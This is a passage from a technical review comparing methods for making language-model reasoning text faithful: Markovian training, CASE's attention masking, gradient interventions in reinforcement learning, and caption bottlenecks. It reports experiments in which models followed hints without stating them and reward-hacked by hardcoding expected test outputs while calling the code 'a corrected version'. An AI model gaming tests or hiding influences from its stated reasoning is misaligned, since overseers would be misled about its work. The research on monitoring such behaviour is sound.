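| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| Many academic subjects (MMLU) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
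| Short word problems (SVAMP) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Sums of 15 numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Average | 19.2% | 66.6% | 70.2% |

Losing access to the question lowers scores by 3.6 points on average. The drop is 13.2 points on MMLU and 6.2 on GSM8K, while the differences on the other three sets are small enough to be chance. MMLU questions often have long answer options, and a text of at most 150 tokens may not include everything the model needs from them.

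The large gains over the original model come partly from learning to write short, self-contained text. The original model's MMLU score was below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. In one GSM8K problem, the largest frog weighs 120 pounds, ten times as much as the smallest, and the task is to find the difference between their weights. The original model writes the equation 10x = 120 and then runs out of space. The trained model restates both facts, divides 120 by 10 to get 12, and subtracts 12 from 120 to get 108 pounds.

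Because this text ends with the answer, the model can copy 108 in the final step without using the division. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that a model could work out its answer while reading the question and then write a justification. They therefore claim that the text is sufficient for the answer, not that it fully reflects the model's computation.

They consider such after-the-fact justification unlikely on hard problems, because the model cannot finish the computation while still reading the question. This argument is convincing for the sums of 15 numbers, where the trained model writes a running total after each addition, but less so for school science, where a model may recognise the right option as soon as it has read the question.

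The method also works better for some models than for others. Qwen3 4B rose from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K, but only from 0.0% to 0.5% on the sums.

### What corrupted and borrowed texts reveal

To test how much each model depends on its text, Viteri and colleagues deleted tokens, replaced characters or digits, and cut off the beginning or end. They did this at five levels of severity, both for the Markovian model and for the model that could see the question. On average, the Markovian model lost more accuracy than the other model on four of the five sets:

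| Questions | Extra accuracy lost by the Markovian model (points) |
|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 25.0 |
| SVAMP | 11.2 |
| GSM8K | 5.3 |
| MMLU | 4.4 |
| Sums of 15 numbers | −1.5 |

Replacing 20% of the characters in the sums cut both models' correct answers by about half. Viteri and colleagues suggest that the model with access to the question may have done slightly worse because the correct numbers in the question contradicted the garbled calculation.

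Much of the overall pattern follows from the design, because deleting the whole text leaves the Markovian model with nothing to answer from, while the other model can still use the question. The results confirm that the bottleneck works, but they provide little evidence about whether the text is accurate. The small gap on GSM8K probably also means the other model already relied heavily on its text there.

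Viteri and colleagues then gave Llama's GSM8K texts to Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and the much smaller GPT-2. As Llama's training progressed, its texts helped all three models predict the correct answers better. None had access to Llama's hidden states, so the benefit must have come from the words. But a model can copy "108 more pounds" without following the division that leads to it. The improvement is therefore better evidence that the texts state their results plainly than that the steps are useful.

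A text can still carry content that a reader misses. Viteri and colleagues think this unlikely here because the penalty keeps the writing close to the original model's and because training tends to find ordinary reasoning more easily. They also argue GPT-2 is too limited to benefit from a sophisticated code. They have not yet tested how well people understand the texts.

### Hiding the question but keeping the hidden states

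In CASE, Wang and colleagues combine an attention mask with fine-tuning on four sets of examples. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote the reasoning in these examples. The table shows how the sets would look for the problem about James's sprints, whose correct answer is 540 metres.

| Training set | Question | Text | Answer the model learns to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The original problem | Correct steps | 540 |
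| Changed text | The original problem | Steps that lead to 450 | 450 |
| Misleading question | The problem plus "An MIT professor believes the answer is 600" | Correct steps | 540 |
| Empty question | None | Correct steps | 540 |

The model learns to write text from the standard set only. On the other three sets, training changes only how it answers, so the model learns to follow a wrong text without learning to write one.

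Training on the changed-text set makes the answer depend more on the text, but it also makes the model less likely to catch a mistake at the last step. The model is trained to answer 450 even though the question shows that 540 is correct.

At inference, a mask stops the answer from attending to the whole question, but part of the question's content remains available. Multiple-choice options stay unmasked. On true-or-false questions, the mask covers only 80% of the question's tokens, because without the statement the model may have no basis for choosing an answer. The answer can also still attend to the hidden states at the text's positions, which the model computed with access to the question.

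Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness with the truncation and filler tests that Lanham and colleagues used. They also count how often the answer changes when they replace the text with one supporting a different answer, and how often it stays the same when they change the question but keep the text. They combine the four results in a geometric mean, so a low score on any one test sharply lowers the combined score. Across three models and four sets of questions, CASE scored on average 37% higher, in relative terms, than the strongest alternative in each comparison. Its average accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 74.8% for the strongest alternatives.

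Most of this improvement seems to come from the mask. For Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Easy, the combined score was 0.165 for the original model, 0.217 with the training alone, 0.627 with the mask alone and 0.646 with both. The mask also raises some scores almost automatically. If the model cannot see the question and dots replace the text, it can only guess from the options, so its answer will often change. The 37% gain is therefore good evidence that the answer depends more on the text and its hidden states, but weak evidence that the text has become more accurate.

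### How much the words carry without their hidden states

Wang and colleagues also compared the mask with deleting the question and having the same trained model read the text afresh. This comparison comes close to isolating what the hidden states add to the words:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy, question masked | Accuracy, question deleted | Combined score, masked | Combined score, deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
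| ARC-Easy | 94.4% | 93.8% | 0.646 | 0.374 |
| ARC-Challenge | 86.8% | 85.6% | 0.650 | 0.444 |

The mask does better on both measures, but the differences in accuracy are only three and six questions out of 500. This suggests that the words contained nearly everything the model needed for these science questions, though the answer options may also have helped it. On harder problems, the hidden states can matter more. In the *MEMENTO* experiments, discarding them and recomputing from the words lowered Qwen3-8B's score on competition mathematics by 15 points.

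The much larger gap in the combined score is weak evidence that the words lack information. Wang and colleagues warn against concluding that the visible text is insufficient, because deletion changes the prompt as well as the hidden states. After deletion, changing the question while keeping the text changed 20.2% of the answers on ARC-Easy, compared with 0.2% under the mask. This result, which contributes to the combined score, is also hard to explain, because an answer produced without access to the question should not depend on it. Random variation in the model's output or differences in the answer options may be responsible.

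Changing the question changes the hidden states at the text's positions, even if the words stay the same. Yet the answers hardly changed, as the 0.2% shows, so on these questions the words seem to have mattered far more than anything else the hidden states held about the question.

The results for yes-or-no questions suggest the opposite. Wang and colleagues tried masks of different sizes on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require background knowledge. When the mask covered the whole question, changing the question while keeping the text still changed 65.0% of the answers, whereas random guessing would change only about half. The mask leaves the hidden states as the only route from the question to the answer, so they probably carried information that helped decide the answer.

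The difference may arise because the text for a science question often points to one of the visible options, whereas a model judging whether a statement is true also needs the statement itself. The same facts can make one statement true and its opposite false, so if the text does not repeat the statement, the model can recover it only from the hidden states. Wang and colleagues likewise attribute the change in answers to the loss of information about the question.

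### Changing only what training reinforces

Jia and colleagues leave the model's attention unrestricted when it answers and intervene only during reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model writes several responses to each question, a program scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. Four methods change the update but not the responses or the scores:

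- **Update mask:** the update recomputes each response with the answer unable to attend to the question.
- **Gradient mask:** the model computes attention as usual, but the update does not reinforce the answer's attention to the question.
- **CoT gradient:** only the positions in the reasoning text contribute directly to changes in the model's weights.
- **FACT:** the update shifts the hidden states at the question's positions in a direction that increases the training error, so the model learns to rely on them less.

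Jia and colleagues first trained a one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on arithmetic problems. Each problem mentioned a Stanford professor's guess, and copying it gave the right answer 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses, but its chain-of-thought text rarely contained the guessed number. All four methods made the number appear there much more often.

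This measure is less informative than it looks because it counts any text that contains the number. When the professor's guess is right, a correct calculation will contain the same number even if the model ignored it.

Jia and colleagues got better evidence by changing the guessed value in either the question or the text and comparing how much each change affected the answer. As ordinary training continued, changes to the question increasingly had the larger effect. With CoT gradient and the two masks, changes to the text affected the answer about as much as changes to the question, or more. CoT gradient also made the model considerably more accurate when the guess was wrong, so it reduced the model's dependence on the hint as well as making it more visible.

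In a second experiment, larger Gemma 3 models repaired faulty programs and earned a reward for passing tests they could see. A model could cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs for those tests. With every method Jia and colleagues used, the 4-billion-parameter model learned to pass nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones, and it cheated more as training went on.

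The methods differed in whether a reader could see the cheating. The reasoning text almost never contained the table with ordinary training or the gradient mask, but it often did with the other three methods. Results for the 12-billion-parameter model were similar.

In a published example, the text describes the program as "a corrected version" and then gives the table. A reader who checks the code can spot the cheat despite that description, which is useful for monitoring, but only if the reader knows what to look for.

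Jia and colleagues then tested whether the effect extends to hints absent from training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints and added wrong hints afterwards. The model followed them about as often after CoT gradient as after ordinary training. Its explicit acknowledgments of the hints stayed stable during CoT gradient training but declined during ordinary training. Both methods gave the same accuracy without hints. The two masks required too much compute to test at this scale, because the compute they need grows with the square of the text's length.

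None of these methods creates a bottleneck in the finished model. The model can still attend to the question when it answers, so the text may omit an influence on the answer that training did not lead the model to state.

### Giving the text to a separate reader

A separate program or network can read the text without sharing any hidden states with the model that wrote it. An early example is *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023). As Viteri and colleagues describe it, a language model rewrites the question in code or another formal language, and a solver runs the result.

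For James's sprints, the model could write a short program that sets the number of sprints to 3, the length to 60 and the number of sessions to 3, and multiplies them. The solver would return 540. If someone changed 60 to 50, the solver would return 450 because it has no access to the question and cannot correct the error. We can also follow each step from the program to the answer exactly, which we can't do when a language model reads a text.

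The solver does not check how the language model turned the question into a program. A program that only prints 540 would give the same answer without explaining it. The approach also works only for problems that people can express formally, whereas Viteri and colleagues chose natural language so their method could cover a wider range of tasks.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* applies the same separation to images while keeping ordinary language. For most of the image collections, the system works as follows:

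1. A frozen vision-language model writes five captions for a photograph, following a prompt that asks for visible features such as colour, shape and texture.
2. Software replaces the names of classes and broader groups with a neutral phrase such as "the object."
3. A separate text classifier scores the possible labels for each caption.
4. The system averages the scores and chooses the highest.

The classifier never receives the photograph or any features computed from it. The captioner stays frozen, so the classifier's errors cannot change the captions. This resembles the sequential training of a concept-bottleneck model, with captions in place of concept values. Removing class names prevents the captioner from naming the bird and leaving the classifier to copy the name.

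On the bird data, the caption system identified the species correctly 76.9% of the time. A related system whose classifier also sees image features reached 81.0%, and the strongest concept-bottleneck model in the comparison reached 86.7%. On photographs of flowers, the caption system reached 84.2%, while several other designs exceeded 94%, so its captions probably left out details that distinguish the species. On photographs of food, it did better than the other designs, with 93.7%. These comparisons are rough because the systems use different underlying networks.

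To test whether a person could change the label by editing a caption, the researchers selected the 20 classes that the system most often got wrong in each of three collections. They added one phrase to every caption of an image from these classes. The phrase was the one that most influenced the classifier in favour of the correct class:

| Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after adding one phrase | Reported gain (points) |
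|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 60.6% | 72.8% | 12.2 |
| Everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-100) | 62.3% | 75.2% | 13.0 |
| Birds | 41.7% | 55.5% | 13.8 |

The design guarantees that the captions affect the labels. But the researchers used the correct class to choose each phrase, and the phrase had already proved influential on other images of that class. A person correcting a caption without knowing the species might choose a less helpful phrase. Each chosen phrase also described the class in general, so it might not have been true of the photograph.

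*Caption Bottleneck Models* calls the architecture free of leakage, which is true in the sense that no image features bypass the caption. But the classifier can still learn from any regularity in the captioner's wording. If the captioner tended to call one bird species "elegant" for reasons unrelated to its appearance, the word could help determine the label, and a reader would see the word but misunderstand why it mattered.

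### What each design guarantees

Some tasks force a model to use its text even without a special design. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) considers "maximally serial" tasks, which require many dependent steps. It argues that replacing the chain of thought with text from a shallow procedure that does not read the chain lowers accuracy to a ceiling set by the task. This holds however developers trained the model, because training can change only what the model writes in its chain.

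The table compares how the designs work after training. For images, "question" means the photograph. The last column shows whether people can list every possible concept in advance.

| Design | Is the question hidden from the answer? | Are hidden states discarded? | Must the text be used? | Is the vocabulary fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning model | No | No | Only on sufficiently serial tasks | No |
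| Training methods of Jia and colleagues | No | No | No, but training encourages it | No |
| CASE | Mostly; answer options or part of the question stay visible | No | Largely, but its hidden states can add to the words | No |
| Markovian training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Caption bottleneck model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, though software removes class names |
| Written program run by a solver | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only the formal language's own commands |
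| Concept-bottleneck model with hard values | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a list of concept values | Yes |
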